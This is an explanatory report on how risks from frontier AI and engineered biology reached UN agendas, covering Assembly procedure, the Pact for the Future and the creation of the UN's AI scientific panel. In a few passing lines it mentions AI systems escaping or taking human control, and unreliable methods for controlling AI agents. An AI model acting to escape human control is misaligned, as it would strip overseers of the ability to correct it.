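# How risks from AI and engineered biology reached multilateral agendas, and what has held them back

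## What it means for a risk to be on a multilateral agenda

A multilateral agenda is the set of matters that states have agreed to take up together in an intergovernmental body, such as the United Nations (UN) General Assembly or a conference of the parties to a treaty. Since about 2021, frontier AI and engineered biology have become more prominent on such agendas. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Engineered biology is the deliberate design or alteration of organisms, genes or biological parts, including with AI tools. Both are dual-use, meaning they can serve peaceful or harmful ends. For example, a technique that helps a laboratory make a vaccine may also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. Much of the diplomacy concerns global catastrophic risk, the risk of harm severe enough to damage human well-being across the world. Some participants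 also speak of existential risk, which threatens humanity's survival or long-term future.

Being "on the agenda" can mean anything from a passing line in a speech to a legal prohibition, and much depends on which body has taken up the risk. States banned biological weapons in the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), when genetic engineering had barely begun. General-purpose AI was almost absent from intergovernmental discussions until OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. It now attracts far more attention than biology, but there is still no UN treaty on it.

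### Who can decide what

All 193 UN member states sit in the General Assembly, with one vote each. *Mining United Nations General Assembly Debates* (2024) summarises the Assembly's functions as overseeing the UN's budget, choosing the non-permanent members of the Security Council and making recommendations in the form of resolutions. The Assembly can settle the UN's own affairs (money, elections, the creation of new UN panels), and it can call a conference or ask for a report, but its resolutions cannot oblige a state to change its laws. It has even less power over companies. AP pointed out in 2023 that the UN's members are governments, while private companies drive the development of AI.

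Much of the detailed drafting happens in the Assembly's six Main Committees. Each committee covers different subjects, and every member state has a seat on all six. The First Committee handles disarmament and international security, the Second handles economic and financial questions, and the Fifth handles the budget. A committee approves a draft and passes it to the full Assembly for the final decision. Different committees can therefore consider different uses of the same technology, such as AI in weapons and AI for development.

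The Security Council has fifteen members and can make decisions that bind every UN member. A substantive decision needs nine votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. The veto does not apply to procedural decisions, so any one of the five can block a resolution but not a meeting. The Council's remit is international peace and security, so a government that wants it to discuss a technology has to show the connection. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), France did so in September 2026 by arguing that AI makes dual-use expertise in the cyber, biological and chemical fields easier to get.

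Treaty conferences are separate from both, and the parties to a treaty meet under their own rules. At a review conference, held every few years, they assess the treaty and decide on further work. They can set up working groups, agree on how to interpret an article, or negotiate an amendment or a protocol, which binds only the states that accept it. The Assembly can encourage such a conference but cannot make its decisions.

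The UN secretariat is the organisation's staff, led by the Secretary-General, António Guterres, whose term runs until the end of 2026. It can study issues, propose measures and convene meetings. Under Article 99 of the UN Charter, the Secretary-General may also bring to the Security Council any matter that he thinks may threaten peace, but he cannot make rules for states. For example, Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that Guterres was to co-host a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026 on his proposed AI risk management framework, with no negotiated outcome planned. His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said of the framework, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation".

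### Voting and consensus

Most Assembly decisions need a simple majority of the members present and voting, and abstentions do not count. "Important questions", including recommendations on peace and security and budget matters, need two-thirds. Votes can be close. Khalilur Rahman of Bangladesh was elected President of the session that opened in September 2026 by 99 votes to 91, with 96 required, according to the United Nations transcript.

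Consensus is adoption without a vote. At the United Nations, the chair often says, "Is there any objection? I hear none. It is so decided." Silence counts as agreement, so consensus is easier to reach than unanimity, because a delegation that dislikes a text can let it pass and record its reservations afterwards. It is harder to reach than a majority, since any one state can block the text by objecting. The effect of an objection depends on the forum. In the General Assembly, supporters of a blocked text can still call a vote, but they don't have that option at a treaty conference whose rules or settled custom require consensus.

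In 2025 Mexico brought the First Committee a draft on the risks of integrating AI into the command and control of nuclear weapons. The committee adopted it by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, and a United Nations document then listed it among the drafts before the full Assembly. The text also provided for the subject to go on an agenda in the literal sense, as a sub-item of the same name on the provisional agenda of the Assembly's next session. Under a consensus rule, any of the eight opponents could have blocked the draft. Voting allowed the committee to adopt it, but without the agreement of some of the states whose conduct it concerns, since France and North Korea, both nuclear-armed, voted against it.

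Diplomats often have to choose between a consensus text and a stronger one adopted by vote. The powers that own the technology at least acquiesce to a consensus text, usually because the drafters have removed whatever those powers would not accept. A voted text can be stronger, but those powers can ignore it. The General Assembly leans towards consensus. Reaching Critical Will's *UN General Assembly First Committee* describes the Assembly as a consensus-building body, and AP noted that this ethos often makes it slow.

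### Five degrees of inclusion

Since being on the agenda can mean so many things, it helps to separate five degrees.

The weakest form is a mention in a speech. Every September, leaders address the UN General Assembly in its General Debate, and each can raise any subject without anyone's consent. In 2026, 128 delegations brought up AI, according to Global Issues' *The Takeaway Day 6* (2026). A mention is evidence of interest, but strictly speaking it does not put a risk on an agenda, because states have not agreed to do anything together.

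A dedicated meeting takes more, since someone with the power to convene it has to choose that subject over others. On 23 September 2026, France used its rotating presidency of the Security Council to hold a ministerial briefing on frontier AI. The Center on International Cooperation called this the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI systems, including loss of human control. Biology had a similar meeting on 25 September, when the General Assembly held a high-level meeting on pandemics, three years after the first (Komar, 2026, *UNGA81*). That meeting was about preparedness for outbreaks in general, however, and engineered organisms are only one possible source of those.

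Once a subject has a standing mandate or body, it returns to the agenda without anyone having to persuade states to include it each time. A mandate is a formal decision by states that a body shall do a stated task, usually with a deadline and a budget. The UN General Assembly took such a decision on AI on 26 August 2025, when it set up a scientific panel and an annual dialogue on AI governance, according to *The artificial intelligence we want*, from the UN's information centre for Western Europe (UNRIC).

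Next, governments negotiate a text and have to agree on words that others will later quote back at them. One example is the work in Geneva on autonomous weapons, which *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (Fruet, 2026) counted among the major disarmament meetings of that autumn. A negotiated text does not have to create legal duties. The Pact for the Future, which states adopted in 2024, contains 56 "actions" and is non-binding, as Just Security explained.

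Binding rules are the strongest degree, and the BWC is the example for biology. A treaty can be adopted without becoming binding. States adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty in 1996, but it cannot enter into force until 44 named countries ratify it. Thirty years later, nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and India, although the treaty has 179 parties, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). Russia ratified the treaty but withdrew its ratification in 2023.

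Subjects do not move through these degrees in order. Biological weapons have been subject to binding rules for half a century without regularly featuring in leaders' speeches. Frontier AI went from being almost absent from those speeches to having a standing UN panel in about three years, but it remains well short of binding rules.

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the American political scientist John Kingdon set out why some issues advance and others wait. He studied policymaking in Washington and argued that three things, which develop largely independently, must coincide. Officials must recognise a condition as a problem, often after a shock or a striking new number. A workable proposal must already be available, typically because specialists have been refining it for years. And there must be a political opening, such as a change of government or a shift in public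 mood. Kingdon called the moment when the three meet a policy window, and the people who exploit it policy entrepreneurs. Windows close quickly, and a problem without a ready proposal tends to miss its chance. The account needs some adjustment for the UN, which has no single electorate or legislature and whose openings come largely from scheduled events, such as summits, anniversaries, review conferences and month-long Council presidencies. It also explains when states take up an issue better than what they agree to do about it. An issue can reach the agenda with a weak mandate because the states that had to agree wanted it weak.

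### How people have measured attention

Researchers have long used General Debate speeches as data because nearly every government gives one every year. In *What Drives the International Development Agenda?*, Baturo, Dasandi and Mikhaylov (2017) analysed the statements from 1970 to 2016 by computer to find which development topics states raised and why. They observed that surprisingly little was known about how the UN's development agenda is set.

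Counts of how many speakers raised AI differ. Closing the 2026 debate, Assembly President Rahman said that 128 delegations had raised it, compared with five delegations four years earlier. In November, Gill told reporters that 135 leaders had done so, compared with three in 2017. Other tallies come from AP, Digital Watch Observatory's *AI and Digital @ UNGA 78* (2023), and Anews' *60% of leaders mention AI at UN General Assembly speech* (2026), which reported both a preliminary UN estimate and a separate analysis of the speeches.

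| Year of session | Result | Unit | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 3 | speakers in the General Debate | AP |
| 2022 | 5 | delegations | Global Issues |
| 2023 | "more than 20" | speakers in the General Debate | AP |
| 2023 | 39 | speeches | Digital Watch Observatory |
| 2026 | 128 of 194 | delegations | Global Issues |
| 2026 | over 60% | speakers (preliminary) | Anews |
| 2026 | 122 | countries | Anews |
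| 2026 | 135 | leaders during high-level week | Global Issues |

The gap between 128 and 135 probably arises because Rahman and Gill counted different events. Rahman's number covers the General Debate. Gill spoke of "high-level week", which also includes the Council briefing, the pandemic meeting and other events, so his total would include a leader who raised AI only at one of those, while Rahman's would not. This explanation is an inference, because UN News did not publish a counting method for either figure.

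The starting points differ too. The figure of five is for 2022 and the figure of three is for 2017. The three seems to have come from Guterres. Digital Watch Observatory's *AI at UNGA78* quotes him recalling in 2023 that when he mentioned AI in his 2017 speech, "only two other leaders even uttered the term". If so, Gill compared a whole week in 2026 with only the General Debate in 2017, which makes the growth look a little larger than it was. The growth is still very large on any of these numbers.

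Claims about how AI ranks against other topics are less reliable. Rahman said that more delegations had discussed AI than climate change or human rights. Anews reported that a day later his spokesperson gave preliminary figures of more than 60% of speakers for AI and nearly three-quarters for climate. Both can be right only if the two counts used different search terms, which is quite likely, since "climate" appears in far more sentences than "climate change". The two totals for 2023 suggest how much such choices matter, since one is almost double the other for the same set of speeches.

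The figure of 128 out of 194 speakers in 2026 is not exactly a share of governments, since the UN has only 193 members. Global Issues' *‘Hot debates about hot topics’, a strength not a weakness* (2025) breaks down the previous year's total, also 194, into 189 member states, three observers, the Secretary-General and the Assembly President.

A larger difficulty is that a single mention counts the same as a speech devoted to the topic. *Understanding State Preferences With Text As Data* (2017) introduced a research collection of statements that average 123 sentences, and one sentence is enough for a statement to be counted. In 2023, 94 speakers mentioned some digital theme, but the Digital Watch Observatory measured those themes at only 2.51% of all the language in the speeches. UN Geneva (2023) reported that the UN's text analysis of the same debate ranked climate, development and peace highest.

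A count of speeches that mention AI also doesn't show what the speakers wanted. In 2026 Guterres called for independent oversight of AI, while US President Donald Trump said his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control it, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, spoke mainly about who would share in AI's benefits. Only some of these speeches amount to support for putting AI's risks on an agenda.

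No one appears to have published a comparable count for biological risks, so the common impression that AI has far overtaken biology in leaders' speeches is very likely right but has not been measured. The closest source is Reaching Critical Will's *UNGA Disarmament Index 2025* (2025), which sorts passages from the 2025 debate by country and theme. It also shows that a count would be difficult, because biological danger tends to come up in sentences about something else. Guterres warned that year of technological risks spreading "from biotech to autonomous weapons", and the index lists the passage under AI and autonomous weapons. It lists his remark that no country can stop a pandemic alone under armed conflict and militarism. Anyone counting would also first have to decide whether natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks belong together.

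Boyd and Wilson looked for both subjects in an older study, *Existential Risks to Humanity Should Concern International Policymakers* (2020). They searched documents in the UN Digital Library, the organisation's online archive, and found 97 mentions of existential risk. Of these, 67 (69%) were about nuclear war. The other 30 covered all other dangers and existential risk in general. Boyd and Wilson argued that the UN should take up AI, synthetic biology, geoengineering and supervolcanic eruptions much as it already had nuclear war and near-Earth objects.

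The numbers cover the period before ChatGPT and most of the UN's work on AI. They are also small, and they depend on the words a document uses. A technical paper for a BWC meeting may discuss an engineered pathogen at length without using the language of human extinction. That language has since spread, which would complicate repeating the study. The UN's disaster risk office (UNDRR) and the International Science Council (ISC) have commissioned and published a review of hazards with catastrophic or existential potential. In September 2026 Guterres named runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequalities as "three existential threats", as the Center on International Cooperation noted. A keyword search would count inequality as an existential risk, although few people who study such risks would class it as one.

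Governments also choose which documents and speeches to publish. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) instead interviewed civil servants from the UN, the European Commission, the UK government and the US Congress, along with people from civil society and business. Scepticism was one of the four main themes of the interviews.

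## From the Secretary-General's proposals to the Pact for the Future

In September 2020 the UN's member states marked the organisation's 75th anniversary with a declaration that asked Guterres for recommendations on their common agenda. The request was open-ended and came during the COVID-19 pandemic, when it was easy to argue that the world prepares badly for global emergencies. Guterres responded a year later with the United Nations' *Our Common Agenda* (2021), which made many proposals to states, several of them about catastrophic risk.

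In the chapter on major risks, Guterres argued that technological change, a warming climate and the rise of diseases that jump from animals to people had made several catastrophic and even existential risks possible at once. He supported efforts to define these risks better, but wanted states to act without waiting for agreed definitions. Since nobody could know which crisis would come next, he wanted preparations that would work for any of them. His examples included another pandemic, "a high-consequence biological attack", a cyberattack on critical infrastructure and "technological or scientific developments gone awry". The chapter, written more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, does not mention AI by name.

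It took three years to get from this report to a text that states could adopt. Guterres first appointed a High-level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism, led by Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia, and Stefan Löfven, a former prime minister of Sweden. He asked it to identify where global governance most needed improvement and invited it to consider some of his own proposals. Such a board lets a Secretary-General circulate ideas under other people's names. The board reported in April 2023, and that year the secretariat also issued policy briefs that expanded short passages of the 2021 report into fuller proposals. The General Assembly had meanwhile agreed to hold a Summit of the Future in September 2024, a year later than Guterres had suggested.

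Governments then took over the drafting. According to Global Policy Forum (2024), a group that monitors the UN, Germany and Namibia presented the first draft of a Pact for the Future on 29 January 2024. They had received input from 80 states and groupings and more than 500 contributions from civil society and others. Sweden and Zambia led the talks on one annex, the Global Digital Compact, while Jamaica and the Netherlands led those on the other, the Declaration on Future Generations.

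### The Emergency Platform

The Emergency Platform was the most ambitious of the risk proposals. In 2021 Guterres said it "would be triggered automatically in crises of sufficient scale and magnitude", whatever their cause. It would have no permanent staff or headquarters. Once active, it would bring together national leaders, UN agencies, the international financial institutions, regional bodies, companies, civil society and scientists. States would agree in advance on the criteria for activating and deactivating it, who would take part and how to pay for it. Regular exercises would test these arrangements. The later policy brief, quoted by Elena Kosolapova of the International Institute for Sustainable Development, described the need for a "predictable way" to identify and assemble the right people.

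That brief, the United Nations' *Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks* (2023), presented the platform as "a set of protocols" rather than a body. In it, Guterres explicitly asked the General Assembly for standing authority to convene a platform when a large enough shock occurred. He listed the accidental or deliberate release of a biological agent among the events that might qualify.

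Negotiators narrowed the proposal during 2024. By the middle of the year the draft referred to "emergency platforms", now plural and lowercase, and provided only for developing protocols. The United States said it appreciated this, according to statements collected by Global Policy Forum. The Stimson Center (2024), a Washington think tank, still used the plural name in a September memo, so negotiators seem to have dropped the phrase in the last weeks. It does not appear in Action 54 of the United Nations' *Pact for the Future* (2024), which deals with such crises and in which states ask the Secretary-General to "consider approaches to strengthen the United Nations system response to complex global shocks".

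Much of the bargaining took place in closed consultations, as Raja (2024) reported for the Third World Network, and it is often unclear which delegation asked for which clause. But the clauses leave little doubt that sovereignty was one concern. An automatic trigger would have allowed the UN to declare a global crisis and begin organising the response before the affected governments had agreed. Action 54 therefore makes "national ownership and consent" a guiding principle and requires any new approach to stay "within existing authorities" and involve consultation with member states.

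Action 54 also protects the authority of existing bodies. A new approach may not duplicate the work of the UN's principal organs, including the Security Council and the General Assembly, or of the specialised agencies that respond to emergencies, such as the World Health Organization (WHO) in a pandemic. A separate clause protects the UN's system for coordinating humanitarian aid. Guterres had included "a new war" in his 2021 list of possible crises, but states specified that an armed conflict "does not by itself constitute a complex global shock". This leaves wars to the Security Council rather than to a process that the Secretary-General would convene.

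Russia, Belarus and Nicaragua raised similar points about the Pact as a whole, as described below. But great-power hostility alone does not explain the platform's fate, since the United States had welcomed the protocols and states of very different kinds had reasons to dislike a trigger they did not control.

How much they gave up is debatable. The Secretary-General can still call a meeting in a crisis, and in Action 54 states affirm his role in convening governments and coordinating the wider system. But he lacks prior agreement on when to do so, whom to include and where the money comes from. The case for such agreement is stronger in a fast crisis, such as the spread of an engineered pathogen, because delay in working out who does what then does the most harm. It is weaker in a slow crisis in which governments disagree over resources. A protocol might not have made governments share vaccines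 in 2021, and reluctant states could have ignored a platform imposed on them.

### Institutions for future generations

Guterres's case for representing future people began with an estimate that 10.9 billion people would be born during the rest of the century. Present decisions on climate and technology will affect these people, who have no say in them, and he argued that short-term calculation dominates policymaking. He proposed a Declaration on Future Generations, a "Futures Lab" to improve the UN's long-term analysis, and a Special Envoy to represent the interests of people not yet born. One of the envoy's first tasks would be to explore a new use for the UN's Trusteeship Council, which supervised territories on their way to independence until it suspended its work in 1994. Guterres suggested that the council might give succeeding generations a voice.

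States adopted the declaration but left out most of the proposed institutions. They "take note of the Secretary-General's proposal" for an envoy, which in UN language means acknowledging the idea without endorsing it. They do not mention the Trusteeship Council. Giving it a new role would probably have required amending the UN Charter, which requires ratification by two-thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council.

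The declaration that remains is very broad, with principles and pledges on peace, human rights, poverty, gender equality, disability, migration, education and health, among other subjects. Nearly every existing UN programme could count as serving future generations, which made the text easier to accept but less useful for setting priorities. Catastrophic risk comes up mainly in a commitment to invest in "capacity to better prepare for and respond to future global shocks". The declaration gives governments the primary responsibility, and the UN is to support them "upon their request". The only firm procedural step is a high-level meeting to review the declaration during the Assembly session that opens in September 2028, with a report from the Secretary-General.

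### What states agreed on existential risk, biology and AI

The United Nations' *Pact for the Future* kept the language of existential risk and made it slightly firmer. In what appears to be an early draft, leaders stated that humanity "faces a range of potentially catastrophic and existential risks". The adopted text drops "potentially" and says leaders are "confronted by rising catastrophic and existential risks, many caused by the choices we make". But this sentence is in the second paragraph of the introduction and creates no obligations. Action 54, where one would expect the follow-up, uses the milder term "complex global shocks". It defines these by their disruption to many countries and sectors, so the term covers both a severe financial crisis and a risk that could end civilisation.

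On biology, states reaffirmed their determination to strengthen the BWC. They also decided to improve the processes by which they "anticipate, prevent, coordinate and prepare for" biological risks, whether the release is natural, accidental or deliberate. They would "identify, examine and develop effective measures, including possible legally binding measures" against biological weapons. These commitments are broad, but states created no new body and set no deadline, leaving the work to the treaty's own meetings.

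The summit achieved much more on AI. In the Global Digital Compact, states commit to establish a scientific panel on AI and to initiate a global dialogue on its governance, and they ask the Assembly President to appoint two diplomats to lead talks on how both would work. These were the summit's most concrete new institutions for any of the risks discussed here. But the Compact applies only "in the non-military domain", and its AI provisions give at least as much space to sharing the benefits, building capacity in developing countries and closing digital divides as to danger. States undertake to promote "transparency, accountability and robust human oversight", but the Compact sets no standard for judging whether a company or government has done so.

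In the Pact itself, states agree to "continue to assess" the risks and opportunities of military AI, and to advance talks on lethal autonomous weapons towards "an instrument, without prejudging its nature". That wording allows for a treaty or a non-binding declaration.

Timing must be part of the reason states added institutions for AI while removing them from the Emergency Platform, since ChatGPT was released between the 2021 report and the 2024 text. The two proposals also offered governments different things. An Emergency Platform would have given the Secretary-General more discretion, while the AI bodies would give states a forum. States outside the small groups that had begun to discuss the technology stood to gain most from a forum with universal membership. In a later Assembly debate on the Pact, according to the United Nations record, one delegation warned against letting "a small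 circle or small block" monopolise the governance of new technologies, and wanted the UN to keep the leading role. States could support the panel and the dialogue for that reason without being especially worried about frontier AI.

Just before the Assembly adopted the Pact, the secretariat told it that a group of the Pact's requests, including work on science and foresight, would need only an additional $1.5 million to $1.8 million in 2025. The secretariat could not yet estimate the cost of the AI bodies because states had not decided how those bodies would operate. In its oral statement, it listed no cost for Action 54.

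### The vote of 22 September 2024

Approval of even this text was in doubt on the morning of the summit. According to ABC News' *UN nations endorse a 'Pact of the Future'*, Guterres had three speeches ready: one for approval, one for rejection and one for an unclear result.

The United Nations' official record, *3rd plenary meeting* (2024), shows how Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Vershinin, tried to reopen the text. He pointed out that, under a 2022 Assembly decision, states were to agree the Pact in advance by consensus. Several delegations had since broken the "silence procedure", under which a draft counts as agreed unless someone objects before a deadline. "Strictly speaking, we have nothing to adopt today," he told the Assembly. He complained that delegations had never sat down at one table to negotiate the draft paragraph by paragraph, and that the coordinators had favoured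 Western countries. He proposed continuing negotiations and, failing that, introduced an amendment on behalf of Russia, Belarus and Nicaragua. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 22 September 2024* (2024) lists Iran, North Korea, Syria and Venezuela as further co-sponsors.

The amendment would have added the principle that the UN must not interfere in states' internal affairs. It would also have stressed that UN decisions belong to governments and that the UN should avoid duplicating work. In its report of the day, the United Nations (2024) described the effect as playing down the role of civil society and the private sector.

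The Republic of the Congo responded on behalf of the African Group by proposing that the Assembly take no action on the amendment, using a rule that allows any delegation to move the adjournment of a debate. Mexico and Cameroon supported the motion. Mexico's delegate said that his country would also have liked to add things, but that the draft was the best result possible. Venezuela and Belarus spoke against the motion. The Assembly then adopted it by 143 votes to 7, with France, the United Kingdom and the United States in favour. Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea, Russia, Sudan and Syria voted against. China, Algeria, Cuba, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia were among the 15 that abstained.

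The vote was on a motion to take no action, though some reports, including that of Earth Negotiations Bulletin, treat it as a vote against the amendment itself. The motion let developing countries defeat Russia without voting against non-interference, a Charter principle that many of them hold to firmly. It also mattered that an African country moved the motion, since Vershinin had presented the amendment as protection for the global South against the West. The African Group was not quite unanimous, as the votes of Sudan and Algeria show.

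The Assembly then adopted the Pact without a vote. Vershinin had warned that if the amendment failed, Russia would dissociate itself from the consensus, particularly on disarmament, non-governmental organisations and the UN human rights office. DW reported that Russia did distance itself from the agreement. The Pact therefore counts as a consensus text even though Russia rejects parts of it.

Vershinin also called the Pact "simply a declaration, and a very vague one at that", which creates no obligations automatically. That is correct, but later decisions can build on the Pact, as the Assembly's decisions on AI did in 2025.

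### The Global Risk Report

Guterres did not, however, need states' approval for regular risk reporting. In 2021 he proposed that the UN give states a "Strategic Foresight and Global Risk Report" every five years. Neither the Pact's chapter on science and technology nor the Declaration on Future Generations provides for such a report, although states did ask him to strengthen the UN's capacity for "futures thinking and foresight". He went ahead, and the UN published its first *Global Risk Report* in 2025, with a note tracing the concept to the 2021 proposal.

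The report is based on a survey in which more than 1,100 people from government, business, civil society and academia in 136 countries assessed 28 risks. According to the questionnaire (United Nations, 2024), the UN had identified recipients through academic and professional networks as people with experience of risk. They did not need specialised knowledge of any particular danger. The respondents were not a random sample, so the survey records what a well-connected group of professionals worried about in 2024. It provides little evidence of the actual probability of, for example, an AI system escaping human control.

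IISD's *Inaugural Report Identifies AI, Frontier Tech as Top Risks in 2025-2031* emphasised AI in its coverage of the report, while Dawn's *UN risk report warns world is unprepared for future crises* reported that environmental risks, including inaction on climate change, pollution and biodiversity loss, dominated the list of concerns. The two accounts can be reconciled because the report considered both importance and preparedness, and a risk can stand out on one measure without leading on the other. Biological risks are harder to place because Dawn's summary groups the most serious weaknesses under political, technological, societal and environmental headings, with no separate heading for biology.

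The survey covered the readiness of multilateral institutions, and the report classed eleven of the risks as "global vulnerabilities" for which the world is not prepared. According to IISD, the barriers to joint action included mistrust, gaps in information and a failure to prioritize among risks. Guterres promised several measures in response, beginning with a task team on risks in the "information ecosystem".

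### The proposals in late 2026

By late 2026, Guterres had carried out most of what he could do on his own authority, but the proposals that would have moved power away from states had made little progress.

| Proposal of 2021 | Whose agreement it needed | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summit of the Future | General Assembly | Took place in September 2024 |
| Global risk report | Secretary-General | First edition came out in 2025 |
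| Scientific Advisory Board for the Secretary-General | Secretary-General | In existence by 2024 |
| Declaration on Future Generations | General Assembly | States adopted it in 2024 |
| Special Envoy for Future Generations | Secretary-General, with funds from the Assembly | No appointment appears to have followed |
| Emergency Platform | General Assembly | No platform appears to exist |
| New role for the Trusteeship Council | Probably a Charter amendment | No change |

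The AI bodies are an exception to this pattern because they needed states' agreement and got it. When the scientific panel released its first assessment on 1 July 2026, days before the first Global Dialogue in Geneva, Guterres linked it to the Pact. He said in the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026) that the summit had asked whether international cooperation could keep pace with technology, and that "today offers one answer".

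The Secretary-General's successor will have to deal with the rest. States are due to review the Global Digital Compact in the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027, and the Pact a year later.

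## How the General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI

Between March 2024 and July 2026, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution devoted to AI, then set up a standing scientific panel and an annual meeting on how to govern the technology. States took most of these steps without a vote, which kept the process fast by UN standards but limited the two bodies to powers that no state objected to.

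### The American and Chinese resolutions of 2024

The United States led the talks on the first resolution, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems*, which the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote on 21 March 2024. More than 120 countries backed it, according to IISD. The resolution presents AI as a means to the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's social and economic targets for 2030. In its firmest passage, it calls on governments and others to "refrain from or cease" using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law.

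The text contained little about catastrophic risk. In a comment for the South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, Munoz Tellez wrote that states had recognised some risks, "though not sufficiently" (*UNGA adopts first resolution on Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). She distinguished narrow tools from possible future systems that could take control, and thought the risks of such systems were hard even to imagine.

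China followed with its own resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), which the UN General Assembly adopted on 1 July. It had more than 140 sponsors and American support, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called the American resolution "more general" and said China's was about building capacity. States endorsed the transfer of technology to developing countries, but only "on mutually agreed terms", so the owner of a technology can still refuse. Fu thanked the United States for its help, then criticised a US Treasury proposal to restrict American investment in Chinese AI. The two powers could agree in the Assembly partly because the resolutions did not cover the measures they were taking against each other.

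The two resolutions established that the Assembly would deal with AI, and on what terms, but they created no body and set no deadline. When states set up the scientific panel a year later, they recalled both resolutions and again tied the work to development and digital divides.

### The Advisory Body and the idea of an agency

Guterres had meanwhile appointed a High-level Advisory Body on AI, which he had first proposed in 2020. Its 39 members, from 33 countries, began a twelve-month term on 26 October 2023, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. The body published an interim report that December and its final report on 19 September 2024, three days before the Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future.

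In the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity*, they made seven recommendations:

- an international scientific panel on AI
- a policy dialogue on its governance
- an exchange on technical standards
- a network for building capacity
- a global fund
- a global framework for data
- an AI office in the UN secretariat

States included the panel and the dialogue in the Global Digital Compact. Both were among the cheapest items on the list, and neither required any government to change its policies. The fund was still a proposal in July 2026.

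The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI also considered a much stronger option, an international AI agency. It discussed the idea separately, among its reflections on institutional models, and did not include it in its seven recommendations. Such an agency is usually compared to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear sites to check what governments have declared. An AI equivalent would need access to data centres and unreleased models. Private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025. The United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%. An inspectorate would therefore depend on the consent of two governments and a few companies. States did not provide for one in the Compact or in the resolution that carried it out.

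### What the Scientific Panel may do

Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations on that resolution, number 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Assembly adopted it without a vote on 26 August 2025. It creates the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years.

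The Secretary-General issues an open call for candidates, draws up a list of 40 people and submits it to the Assembly, which appoints them. Governments may nominate people, and he must give their nominations "due consideration", but he chooses who goes on the list. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and members must keep doing so. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

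The Panel's main product is an annual "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive summary report". The Panel can report, for example, that methods for controlling AI agents are unreliable, but it is not supposed to tell governments to ban the agents. It may also issue thematic briefs. It works by "synthesizing and analysing existing research", and the resolution does not give it the right to test a model or to demand data from a company or government.

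Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the Panel, defended this restriction at the launch of its first report. According to the UN transcript, he said that recommendations would politicise the work and "pollute" its ability to provide evidence. His co-chair, the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa, said the restriction made the report usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila". The restriction must also have made the resolution easier to adopt, since a government can accept a summary of research without accepting the UN's advice on what laws to pass.

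In return, the members have considerable freedom. A secretariat under Gill, the technology envoy, supports them, but the UN does not review or approve their findings, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Governments do not approve the text either. In the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), by contrast, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. That process is slow and can weaken the wording, but governments then find it difficult to disown the result.

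### Why the scope is non-military

The Compact already applied only to civilian uses of AI, and negotiators made the limit stricter as they worked on the UN General Assembly resolution. The second revision only described the Compact as covering "the non-military domain". The third stated that the resolution itself did not cover military development or use. By 17 July 2025, the draft had extended the limit to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue", and states adopted that wording.

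The drafts do not show who asked for these changes. Military AI already had its own forums, such as the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. Governments with advanced armed forces also had an interest in keeping a new scientific panel away from their programmes, and any one of them could have blocked consensus.

The boundary is awkward for dual-use technology. In its first report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) left out autonomous weapons. It also concluded that the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies falls outside its mandate "to the extent that they concern military domain". So the Panel can study whether a chatbot would help a terrorist group make a pathogen, but not whether the same chatbot would help a state weapons programme make the same pathogen.

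### The vote on the 40 members

The open call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. Guterres announced his choices on 4 February 2026 (IISD, *UN Secretary-General proposes experts to serve on scientific panel on AI*). The list had 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries, with two people each from China, Germany and the United States.

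The Assembly would normally have approved such a list without a vote, but the United States asked for one. Its delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*. Seventy-two of the 193 member states did not take part.

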